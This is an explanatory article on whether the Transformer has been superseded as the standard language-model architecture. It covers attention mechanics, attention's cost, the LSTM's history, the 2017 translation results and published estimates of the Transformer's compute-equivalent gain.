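# Has the Transformer Architecture Been Superseded?

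## What is a Transformer, and what would it mean to supersede it?

The Transformer is a neural network design that has for some years been the standard one for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, as a replacement for the recurrent networks that were then the leading design. Recurrent networks process a text step by step and carry forward a memory of fixed size. Many of them already used attention, an operation that compares the pieces of a text directly with one another, as an add-on. The Transformer uses attention without the recurrence.

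Researchers have since proposed many successors. Whether one has replaced the Transformer depends on how the strongest current models work and on what "superseded" means, since a new design can partly replace the old one, or cost less and still go unused.

### Next-token prediction, loss and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For the opening "So long and thanks for", an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model might give 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

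Developers train and compare such models by the probability they assign to the token that actually came next. The penalty for one prediction is −ln p, where p is that probability. If the next token was "all", with a probability of 0.44, the penalty is 0.82; if it was "that", with a probability of 0.08, the penalty is 2.53. The loss is the average penalty over a long text, and lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. For two predictions with those penalties, the loss is 1.67 and the perplexity is 5.3, about the same as guessing among five equally likely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing perplexities across models that split text into tokens differently. Splitting text into smaller tokens gives more predictions, each of them easier, so perplexity falls even if the model predicts the text as a whole no better.

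Three things determine the loss: the network's architecture, its size and its training. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, give separate pseudocode for architecture and training. The architecture is an algorithm that takes tokens and parameters and returns probabilities. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on a body of text, and it would work for other networks too. Jurafsky and Martin likewise explain training without specifying the network, which they say could be, for example, an older recurrent design (the LSTM) or one of a newer family (state-space models). Size is the number of layers and the width of the vectors, and a developer can increase both without changing the design. On Phuong and Hutter's description, GPT-3 is GPT-2 made larger, with a single line of the pseudocode changed, so its improvement over GPT-2 was mostly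 not due to a new architecture.

The same distinction makes it hard to attribute any one product's success to its architecture. Raschka (2025) observes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that datasets and training techniques vary widely between models and that developers often document them poorly.

### Inside one block

A Transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the 2017 model), and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, all with the same layout. Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) gives 12 to 96 or more as the usual depth. In the form that most language models use, a block does this:

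y = x + Attention(norm(x))

h = y + FeedForward(norm(y))

Here x stands for the vectors that enter the block and h for those that leave it.

Attention is the only part of the block that passes information from one token position to another, which is called sequence mixing. Jurafsky and Martin show why this is needed with the words "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". Here "it" could refer to the chicken or the road, so a useful vector for "it" has to draw on both.

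The feed-forward layer processes each position separately, using the same weights for all of them. In the 2017 model it expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the result back to 512. This layer holds about 2.1 million weights, while the attention layer holds roughly 1 million. An architecture that replaces only the attention therefore keeps the layer with about two thirds of the block's weights.

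The "x +" and "y +" are residual connections. Each layer adds its result to its input instead of overwriting it, so the original vector carries through the whole stack. Normalisation ("norm") subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. This keeps the numbers in a range where training works well. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each addition. Raschka notes that GPT and most later models normalise before each layer instead, as in the two lines above.

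After the last block, a matrix converts each vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers, so that the results are positive and sum to one.

### Self-attention, worked through for three tokens

The attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query represents the token as the one whose vector the layer is updating. The key represents it as a candidate for comparison with other tokens' queries, and the value is what it contributes once the layer has settled the weights. With the queries, keys and values of the whole text stacked as rows of the matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

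Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query or key. A language model adds a mask: it sets the score for every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, so that the prediction at each position depends only on the text up to that point.

Take the text "the cat sat", with d = 2 and made-up numbers.

| Token | Query | Key | Value | Weights on the / cat / sat | Output |
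|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | 1 / masked / masked | (10, 0) |
| cat | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 10) | 0.33 / 0.67 / masked | (3.3, 6.7) |
| sat | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (5, 5) | 0.07 / 0.62 / 0.31 | (2.3, 7.7) |

For "sat", the layer multiplies the query (1, 2) by each key, number by number, and adds the products. This gives scores of 1 for "the", 4 for "cat" and 3 for "sat" itself. Dividing by √2 gives 0.71, 2.83 and 2.12, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.07, 0.62 and 0.31. The output is the weighted sum of the three values, 0.07 × (10, 0) + 0.62 × (0, 10) + 0.31 × (5, 5), or about (2.3, 7.7). The new vector for "sat" therefore comes mostly from "cat". This preference is not programmed by hand but follows from the three matrices, which are learned in training.

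Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by √d because large scores make training difficult. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, the value in the 2017 model, scores typically lie about 8 from zero, and a gap of 8 between two scores makes one weight about 3,000 times the other. The softmax then puts nearly all the weight on one token, and small changes to the matrices barely alter the result, so the gradients used in training are very small. After the division, a typical gap is about 1 and the ratio about 2.7.

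One such computation is called a head. A single head has to average over all the relations between tokens that might matter, so each layer of the 2017 model ran eight heads in parallel, each with its own three matrices, and combined their outputs.

### What attention costs

The three-token example took 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 comparisons. A text of n tokens takes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons per head in each layer, or about 5 × 10¹¹ for a million tokens. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

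This was not a serious drawback in 2017. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that the computation in an attention layer is proportional to n² × d and that in a recurrent layer to n × d², where d is now the width of the model's vectors. Attention therefore takes less computation when n is smaller than d, and sentences for translation were nearly always shorter than the model's width of 512. At a million tokens, attention takes about 2,000 times as much computation as recurrence. For long texts, they already suggested comparing each token only with its neighbours, although information from far away then needs several layers to arrive.

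Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that attention's computation must grow quadratically with context length unless a basic conjecture in complexity theory is false. The proof covers only attention, so it leaves open whether an operation that needs less computation would work as well in a language model. Dubach's statement that doubling the context quadruples the computation applies only to attention's comparisons between tokens, since the work in the feed-forward layers only doubles.

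Transformers also need a lot of memory to generate text. Because of the mask, a new token never alters the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the program can store them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. Each new token then needs only one query and one pass over the stored keys, but the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. Dubach estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters needs a cache of roughly 320 GB for a million tokens, more than most hardware can hold. This estimate is plausible because a model with 80 layers that stores 1,024 numbers for the keys and 1,024 for the values in each layer, at two bytes per number, needs about 330 KB per token.

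These two limitations have driven most attempts at a successor. Some designs compare fewer pairs of tokens, some shrink the cache, and some return to a fixed-size memory. Some depart much further from the 2017 design than others, so whether the Transformer has been superseded depends partly on which of them still count as Transformers.

### Four tests of "superseded"

People who bet on whether the Transformer will be superseded have had to define what counts as one. Manifold, a website where users trade on predictions, hosts several such questions with different rules. Its *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* defines a "transformer-like" design by a list of required components, including multi-head self-attention, and a list of permitted changes. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* describes a wager between two researchers on the Transformer's lead in 2027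 and also refers to a "Transformer-like" model. Four tests cover most of what people seem to mean by superseding the Transformer.

Under the strictest test, the Transformer has been superseded when the strongest models contain no attention at all. The Transformer set this standard in 2017 by using no recurrence. But a model with a single attention layer among a hundred recurrent ones would fail, so the test seems to favor the Transformer too much.

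Under the majority test, the Transformer has been superseded if something other than attention does most of the sequence mixing in the strongest models. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* applies this test by counting parameters in the mixing layers. It counts linear attention, which can be run as a recurrence, as attention, but not state-space models. Classifying linear attention as a recurrence instead could reverse the verdict on the same model.

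A new design passes the gain test if it reaches the same loss as the old one with many times less training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. If the old design needs 10²⁵ operations and the new one needs 2 × 10²⁴, the gain is fivefold. The comparison is fair only if both designs use the same data and the same tokens. The threshold for "many" is a choice, though a factor of 1.2 would hardly be enough and a factor of ten surely would. The test also ignores the resources needed to run the model, so a design that only shrank the cache would show no gain, however useful it was.

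The adoption criterion is met when developers choose the new design by default for their largest models. Their choices reflect information that outsiders lack, including the results of their own failed experiments, but also reflect caution. One trader on Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* bet on the Transformer partly because it would be surprising if laboratories risked a large training run on a new architecture. That question also resolves in the Transformer's favour if the contest is too close to call, which puts the burden of proof on the challenger.

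Suppose a model with 48 blocks leads the usual benchmarks. It uses a recurrent layer to mix tokens in 36 blocks and full attention in the other 12. It matches the loss of a comparable Transformer while using 1.3 times less training compute. Only the 12 attention blocks need a cache that grows with the text, so the model uses nearly three quarters less memory on long texts. Half of the large developers adopt this design, and the others keep using attention in every block.

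This model fails the absence test because 12 blocks still use attention, and its factor of 1.3 falls short of "many times". Adoption is undecided. The new design seems to pass the majority test, with three quarters of the layers, but that depends on what one counts. If the vectors have 4,000 numbers, the 2017 cost formulas, which leave out constant factors, imply that the recurrent layers do about twelve times as much work as the attention layers on a text of 1,000 tokens. On a million tokens, the attention layers do about eighty times as much work as the recurrent layers. Whether the network is mostly recurrent or mostly attention therefore depends on the length of the text if one counts work, but not if one counts layers or, as Manifold does, parameters.

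All four tests need facts that developers may not publish. Counting layers requires a published design, and measuring a gain requires training both designs under the same conditions, which for the largest models only their developers can afford. Raschka compares only open models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. For a closed model, outsiders must rely on indirect signs such as price, speed and the length of text it accepts, and a low price for long texts fits a recurrent layer about as well as it fits attention over fewer pairs. Where public information does not settle the matter, Manifold counts a model as a Transformer if its developer describes it as one. Under that rule, a laboratory could make most of a model's layers recurrent and still call it a Transformer, and the model would count as evidence that the architecture had not been superseded.

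## Why did the Transformer replace the LSTM?

The recurrent networks that led language modelling and translation before 2017 hold their fixed-size memory in a single vector, the hidden state, and update it with every token. In the notation used here, the basic update that Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, start from is

hₜ = σ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)

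Here xₜ is the vector for token t, hₜ₋₁ is the state before that token, and W and U are learned matrices. The sigmoid function σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1. W and U stay the same at every step, so the network can process a text of any length, and each new token takes the same amount of computation.

### Vanishing gradients

The difficulty is in training, which uses the gradient, a measure of how much the loss changes when a weight changes slightly. Suppose the prediction at token 200 depends on a word at token 100. The word affects the prediction through 100 updates, so by the chain rule the gradient contains a product of 100 factors, one for each update. For a single hidden unit, each factor is the unit's recurrent weight times the slope of σ. If every factor is 0.9, the product is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and the word has practically no effect on training. If every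 factor is 1.1, the product is about 14,000, and training becomes unstable.

*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) showed why the product usually shrinks. The slope of σ is never more than 0.25, so the factor stays below 1 unless the weight is larger than 4. Larger weights don't help, because they push σ towards its flat ends, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it scales the influence of near and distant tokens by the same factor.

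With a weight of 1, even the largest possible factor leaves only about a millionth of the signal after ten steps. That fits the tutorial *Understanding LSTM* (2019), which estimates that plain recurrent networks can learn from only about the last ten steps.

### The LSTM and its gates

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber addressed this with a memory cell, a unit whose content passes unchanged from one step to the next. The cell connects to itself with a weight of exactly 1 and no σ, so each factor in the product is 1, and the product stays 1 after any number of steps.

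A bare cell of this kind works badly. The same incoming weight has to store a useful token and also keep out the irrelevant ones that follow, so training pulls it in opposite directions. The outgoing weight has a similar conflict between reading the cell and keeping its content away from the rest of the network. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore added gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step. In the form now usual, with constant terms left out, the equations of the LSTM (long short-term memory) are

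fₜ = σ(W₁ xₜ + U₁ hₜ₋₁)

iₜ = σ(W₂ xₜ + U₂ hₜ₋₁)

oₜ = σ(W₃ xₜ + U₃ hₜ₋₁)

gₜ = tanh(W₄ xₜ + U₄ hₜ₋₁)

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × gₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

The vector c holds the contents of the cells, and × multiplies entry by entry. The function tanh resembles σ but ranges from −1 to 1. The input gate i sets how much of the new candidate content g enters the cell, the forget gate f sets how much of the old content remains, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell the rest of the network receives.

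An LSTM cell could record whether the subject of a sentence is plural, although cells in real networks rarely have such a clearly defined role. In "The keys to the old cabinet are", the input gate is close to 1 at "keys", and the cell takes on a value near 1. During "to the old cabinet", the input gate is close to 0 and the forget gate is close to 1, so the cell keeps its value despite the singular noun "cabinet". The output gate opens before the verb, so the network can predict "are" rather than "is". At the end of the sentence, the forget gate drops to 0 and clears the cell.

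The 1997 LSTM had no forget gate, which amounts to setting f to 1 at every step. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, found that it failed on continuous input streams, which have no marked ends where a program could reset the network. On such streams, the cell's content can grow without limit until the network breaks down. With a forget gate, the LSTM learned to reset itself and solved these tasks easily.

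The forget gate brings back some of the old problem, because the factor in the gradient is now f. A gate that stays at 0.99 leaves 0.37 of the signal after 100 steps, but a gate at 0.9 leaves 0.00003, the same as before. But unlike the plain network, the LSTM can learn to keep the gate near 1 where the text requires it. Even the original LSTM could bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps on Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's artificial tasks.

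### Translation through a fixed-size vector

In 2014 Sutskever and colleagues built a translation system from two LSTMs. The first, the encoder, read an English sentence, and its final state became the starting state of the second, the decoder, which wrote the French sentence one word at a time. Each LSTM had four layers of 1,000 cells, and each encoder cell passed on two numbers, its content and its output. The decoder therefore received 8,000 numbers whether the English sentence had five words or fifty.

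BLEU, the usual measure of translation systems, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with human reference translations. On a standard English–French test, five LSTMs with pooled predictions scored 34.81. A phrase-based system, an older type that assembles translations from stored pairs of phrases, scored 33.30, though the best system on that test scored 37.0.

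Much of the LSTM's score came from feeding in the English sentence backwards, which raised a single network's score from about 26 to 30.6. Reversal doesn't change the average distance between a word and its translation, but it brings the first few words of the two sentences close together. Sutskever and colleagues couldn't fully explain the gain but suspected that the short distances made it easier for training to get started. If so, long distances were still a problem even for an LSTM.

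Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, conjectured that the fixed-size vector was the bottleneck. Their encoder keeps one vector hⱼ for each source word. Before the decoder writes word i, it compares its own state sᵢ₋₁ with every one of these vectors and takes a weighted average:

eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

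rᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

The function a is a small feed-forward network trained with the rest of the model, and the decoder uses the average rᵢ to choose the next word. This is nearly the modern form of attention, with the decoder's state as the query and the encoder's vectors as both the keys and the values.

Bahdanau and colleagues trained translation networks with and without attention on the same sentences of up to 50 words. Attention raised the translation score from 17.82 to 26.75. Translation quality fell steeply on longer sentences without attention but did not decline with it, even at 50 words or more. One test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The network without attention began the translation correctly but ended it with the French for "depending on his state of health".

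These results don't prove that a fixed-size vector is too small for a sentence. Sutskever and colleagues reported no difficulty with long sentences, and their best single network scored 30.59 without attention. Bahdanau and colleagues reached only 28.45 with attention, even after longer training, though their network was smaller and had a vocabulary of 30,000 words per language, compared with 80,000 French words for Sutskever and colleagues. A large enough vector could apparently hold most sentences, at least if the network read the English backwards. With attention, a much smaller network could handle them without reversing the English.

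### Recurrence slows down training

Attention was added to an encoder and a decoder that were still recurrent and had to process text in order. Sutskever and colleagues trained on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out thousands of simple operations at once. One GPU processed about 1,700 words per second and eight processed 6,300, less than four times as many. Training took about ten days.

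Google's 2016 translation system took this approach further, with eight LSTM layers in the encoder, eight in the decoder and attention between them (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*). Plain LSTM stacks had worked well up to four layers, barely at six and very poorly beyond eight. Residual connections, which the Transformer later used too, made eight layers trainable.

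To save time, Wu and colleagues put each layer on its own GPU, so that the second layer could start on the first word while the first layer moved on to the second. As a result, only the lowest encoder layer read in both directions, because a layer that also reads from right to left can't pass on complete output until it has read the whole sentence. The decoder's query came from its lowest layer, because a query from the top layer would have delayed each word until every layer had finished the previous one.

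Training on 36 million English–French sentence pairs still took about six days on 96 GPUs. The resulting model was good enough for a commercial product. Human raters found on average 60% fewer errors in its translations of simple, isolated sentences than in those of Google's phrase-based system.

Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2017) dropped recurrence in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*. Their network uses convolutions, which compute the new vector for each position from a small window of neighbouring positions, and a GPU can compute all the windows at the same time. Stacking layers lets each vector draw on more words, so six layers with a five-word window cover 25 words. Each decoder layer also has its own attention to the source sentence. The network scored 25.16 on English–German and 40.51 on English–French, compared with 24.61 and 39.92 for Google's LSTM (Wu and colleagues).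 The English–French model took 37 days to train on eight GPUs, about half the GPU time the LSTM had needed.

### What the 2017 paper reported

A month later, Vaswani and colleagues presented a network with neither recurrence nor convolution. It kept the division into encoder and decoder, each with six blocks. The encoder's attention has no mask, since the whole source sentence is available from the start. Each decoder block has masked attention over the translation so far. It also has a second attention layer that takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder, as in Bahdanau and colleagues' system. The base model has 65 million weights. A larger version, with vectors of 1,024 numbers and 16 heads, has 213 million.

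Vaswani and colleagues compared it with the published results of other single models:

| System | Main way of mixing tokens | BLEU, English–German | BLEU, English–French | Training cost, German (operations) | Training cost, French (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's system, refined with reinforcement learning | LSTM | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| LSTM with a mixture of experts | LSTM | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
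| Gehring and colleagues | Convolution | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Transformer, base | Self-attention | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | Self-attention | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base model took 12 hours to train on eight GPUs, and the big one took three and a half days. On German, the big model beat the best ensemble, a group of networks with pooled predictions, by 2 points. On French, it is unclear whether a single Transformer beat the best ensemble, which scored 41.29, because the paper's abstract and results table give 41.8 for the Transformer but the running text gives 41.0.

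Vaswani and colleagues estimated training compute by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and by an estimate of each GPU's sustained speed. This measures how much hardware a model occupied and may overstate the arithmetic it needed, since a GPU waiting for the previous step counts as working. The French figure for Google's LSTM is based on 96 GPUs running for six days at 2.8 trillion operations per second each. It leaves out the roughly three additional days of reinforcement learning used to reach the score of 39.92, so it probably understates the LSTM's compute.

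The advantage also varied with the task. On French, the big Transformer used about a sixth as much training compute as Google's LSTM and scored higher. On German, it used as much as Google's LSTM and more than twice as much as the convolutional network. The base model scored higher than both the LSTM and the convolutional network on German, with about a third of the convolutional network's compute, but with the same compute it scored lower than both on French.

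Vaswani and colleagues also tested the Transformer on parsing English sentences into grammatical trees. With only 40,000 training sentences and little tuning, a four-layer Transformer scored 91.3 out of 100, compared with 88.3 for an earlier recurrent encoder–decoder trained on the same data and 91.7 for the best network designed specifically for parsing. This was early evidence that the architecture was useful beyond translation.

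### Why it trained faster and reached further

The Transformer's main advantage is that it can process all the positions of a training text at once. In a recurrent layer, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, each hidden state depends on the one before it. A sentence of 50 tokens therefore takes 50 sequential steps, however many processors are free, and the gradient calculation must go back through the same steps. A developer can process many sentences at once on a GPU, but Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that memory limits this when the sequences are long.

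An attention layer has no such chain. The whole text is known during training, so the program can compute the queries, keys and values for all 50 tokens together and multiply them as matrices, while the mask keeps each prediction from using later tokens. The number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers, not the length of the text. This helps only when the text already exists, because a Transformer still generates new text one token at a time. Vaswani and colleagues named less sequential generation as a goal for later work.

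Attention also shortens the path between distant tokens. In a recurrent layer, information from token 1 reaches token 50 through 49 updates, each of which can weaken it. In an attention layer, it gets there in a single weighted sum. A convolutional network with windows of five would need a couple of hundred layers to connect two tokens 1,000 positions apart, or about five if the gaps between the positions in a window grew with each layer. The drawback of attention is that each head averages over tokens. Using several heads helps offset this, and the base model scored 0.9 BLEU points lower with one head instead of eight.

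Finally, the Transformer consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very well. Bahdanau and colleagues had scored each pair of tokens with a small feed-forward network, while Vaswani and colleagues used a dot product. The two need a similar amount of computation in theory, but the dot product is much faster in practice because programmers have heavily optimised matrix multiplication. Earlier work had found that the dot product performed worse than the small network when the vectors were long, so Vaswani and colleagues divided it by √d to try to close that gap.

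### Was it a hardware lottery?

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced the term in its title for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The Transformer looks like a good candidate. GPUs were already fast at the operations it needs, and its designers chose dot-product attention partly for that reason. By contrast, Wu and colleagues had to restrict their LSTM to keep their GPUs busy.

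Suitability for GPUs was not enough on its own, however. Gehring and colleagues' convolutional network also processed all positions in parallel, which they presented as a way to make better use of GPUs. It came out a month before the Transformer and had attention in every decoder layer, yet it scored lower on both translation tasks. The two teams also used different training methods, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that self-attention itself contributed to the Transformer's better results.

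The LSTM lacked a fast way to train, but it did have some suitable hardware. Google translated its users' sentences on its own chip for neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit. Wu and colleagues' system translated a set of 6,003 sentences in 384 seconds on that chip, 1,322 seconds on ordinary processors and 3,028 seconds on a GPU. Wu and colleagues attribute the slow GPU result partly to data transfers during the search for the best translation, a shortcoming of the program rather than the LSTM, so it supports Hooker less than it seems to.

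Whether that was bad luck for the LSTM depends on which other hardware one imagines. A different parallel chip would not have removed the problem, because any machine that gains its speed by doing many operations at once must still run dependent steps one after another. The LSTM would have needed processors that run a single chain of steps very fast. It therefore seems more accurate to call parallel training a real merit of the Transformer, though its value depends on the kind of computer people use.

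Hooker's argument may apply better to the Transformer's challengers. She warns that specialised hardware makes it harder and harder to pursue ideas outside the mainstream. If chip makers design for attention, a new architecture has to compete on hardware built for the Transformer, a disadvantage the Transformer itself did not face in 2017.

### Doubts about the comparison

Another objection was that researchers had not given the LSTM a fair chance. In July 2017, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom retested several recurrent designs in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*. They used a large automatic search to choose the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. Once every design was tuned this way, the standard LSTM beat the newer ones, contrary to published claims, and set records on two small text collections, Penn Treebank and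 Wikitext-2.

Careful tuning apparently improved the LSTM more than adding a memory of recent words did. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) lists a perplexity of 58.3 on Penn Treebank for the tuned LSTM, compared with 72.1 for an earlier LSTM with the extra memory.

Melis and colleagues did not test the Transformer, but they saw little reason to think that unreliable evaluation was confined to language modelling, and they mentioned machine translation in particular. The 2017 comparison has this weakness, because Vaswani and colleagues took their rivals' scores from the literature, while one of them, according to the paper's note on contributions, tuned and evaluated "countless model variants" of the Transformer. In 2018 Chen, Firat and colleagues at Google, in *The Best of Both Worlds*, applied the newer techniques to a recurrent translation model, which then outscored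 the Transformer on both the German and the French test. Much of the Transformer's lead in translation quality therefore seems to have come from methods that an LSTM could also use.

Stephen Merity made a similar point about language models in *Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019). He added a single attention head to an LSTM and trained it for about a day on one GPU. It came fairly close to the best Transformers on a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text one byte at a time. Merity argued, half in jest, that the field could have gone in a different direction if researchers had been as enthusiastic about LSTMs as they were about Transformers. His result doesn't show what would have happened at a much larger scale, where training speed matters most.

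### Adoption, 2018 to 2020

The Transformer became the default for new language models within about a year and a half of its publication. In early 2018 ELMo, a widely used language model from the Allen Institute for AI, was still an LSTM. In June OpenAI released GPT, a stack of 12 Transformer decoder blocks trained to predict the next token and then adapted to tasks such as question answering. Replacing the Transformer with an LSTM lowered the average score across these tasks by 5.6 points, although the LSTM had only one layer, so the comparison was uneven. In October Google introduced BERT, a stack of encoder blocks trained to fill in missing words, which beat both ELMo and GPT on the main benchmarks of the time.

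*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., OpenAI, 2020) made a more careful comparison by training LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes on the same data with the same context length. The LSTMs did as well as Transformers with the same number of parameters on tokens near the beginning of a text, but worse on later tokens. One would expect this if an LSTM's fixed-size state gradually loses details that attention can still retrieve. Hardware cannot easily explain the difference, because the comparison matched the models by size, not training time.

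## How large was the gain, and where do large gains come from?

In the 2017 translation results, the Transformer saved much more training compute on French than on German, so no single number describes its gain. Researchers compare such results using the factor from the gain test, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. It is the training compute an old method uses divided by the training compute a new method needs to match it.

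The factor may differ from one loss to another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function f of compute, where a model trained with the old method and compute C performs as well as one trained with the new method and compute C / f(C). A single figure such as 10 is the value of f at one level of compute, and it applies at every level only if f is constant.

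### Why a gain can grow with scale

As compute grows, the loss of a language model falls roughly along a power law towards a floor, which exists because nobody can predict text perfectly. Write L for the loss and E for the floor. Suppose an old design follows the first of these curves and a new design the second:

L − E = A × C^(−a)

L − E = B × C^(−b)

If the old design uses compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with a different amount, C′. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives C′ = (B/A)^(1/b) × C^(a/b), so the gain is

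C / C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

The gain is the same at every scale if the exponents a and b are equal, and it grows with compute if b is larger. With a = 0.08 and b = 0.10, the gain is proportional to C^0.2, so it becomes ten times as large when compute increases 100,000 times. A new design with a gain of 3 at 10¹⁸ operations would have a gain of 30 at 10²³.

Such a difference in exponents is easy to miss in a small test. Going from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations lowers the loss above the floor by 17% for the old design and by 21% for the new one. If C is the new design's compute instead of the old one's, the gain in this example grows with C^0.25, and 100,000 times the compute multiplies it by 18.

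### Estimates from published results

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected published results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023. For 231 of these, they had the publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the perplexity on one of three standard text collections. They fitted a formula in which loss depends on parameters and data, and each parameter and token counts for more every year because methods improve. On this fit, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months.

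Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, that rate compounds to a factor of about 22,000. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, since they found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They also warn that many improvements probably depend on scale, so nobody should expect today's methods to make a tiny model as good as a huge one. The halving time is uncertain. The March 2024 preprint gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, but the version published at the NeurIPS conference gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months.

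To isolate the Transformer's contribution, they added a term that lowers the loss of every Transformer by the same percentage. The data contained 103 Transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent. In the preprint, the reduction was 4.6%, which corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). In the conference version, it was 5.4%, for a gain of 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5). Such a small reduction in loss is equivalent to a large increase in compute because loss falls slowly as compute grows. The preprint's figures imply that doubling compute lowers loss by less than 2%.

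The formula uses the same exponents for Transformers and other designs, so the gain it estimates can hardly grow with scale. The preprint's estimate is 6.6 at 10²² operations and 7.2 at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas whose exponents change over the years, and these fitted nearly as well, so their data can't show whether the gain grows with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues for a 60-fold gain from the Transformer, but that figure is not the result in either version of their paper. Both versions mention a factor of 61 from a 2020 calculation by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which is probably the source of the confusion. Hernandez and Brown found that a Transformer matched a 2014 recurrent system on English–French translation with 61 times less compute. The 2014 system had no attention, so the factor covers three years of progress on one task. The estimate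 of 7 to 10 is an average across many kinds of model, after removing the general yearly improvement.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used the 2017 translation results to estimate a gain of 20 to 50 times. The lower figure divides 7.7 × 10¹⁹ training operations by the base Transformer's 3.3 × 10¹⁸, and the upper one divides 1.2 × 10²¹ by the big Transformer's 2.3 × 10¹⁹. But 7.7 × 10¹⁹ and 1.2 × 10²¹ are the totals for ensembles of eight of Gehring and colleagues' convolutional networks, trained on German and French respectively, and Sanderson and colleagues mistake the German figure for a French one. An ensemble scores slightly better than a single network but takes several times the computation, so it's a poor baseline for comparing architectures. Against single recurrent networks, the same results give a gain of about 5 to 7 times. Even that is a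 minimum, because the Transformers also scored higher.

Selection bias is a further problem for any estimate from published results, as Whitfill pointed out in a 2025 note. If laboratories with better methods also choose to train larger models, a fit like that of Ho and colleagues can't cleanly separate the effect of methods from that of compute. Correcting for this could make the estimated progress about ten times smaller, according to Gundlach and colleagues' summary.

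### Training both designs at many sizes

Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by training both designs themselves. Their Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and their LSTMs covered a similar range. They trained both on the same web text, split into the same tokens, with 40 tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, assumed a loss floor of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results above 10¹⁶ operations.

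The exponent was 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. At the compute typical of 2017, the ratio is about 77. The formula above gives 1 − 0.067/0.093 = 0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the gain. All of these models are poor by current standards; a loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of 200.

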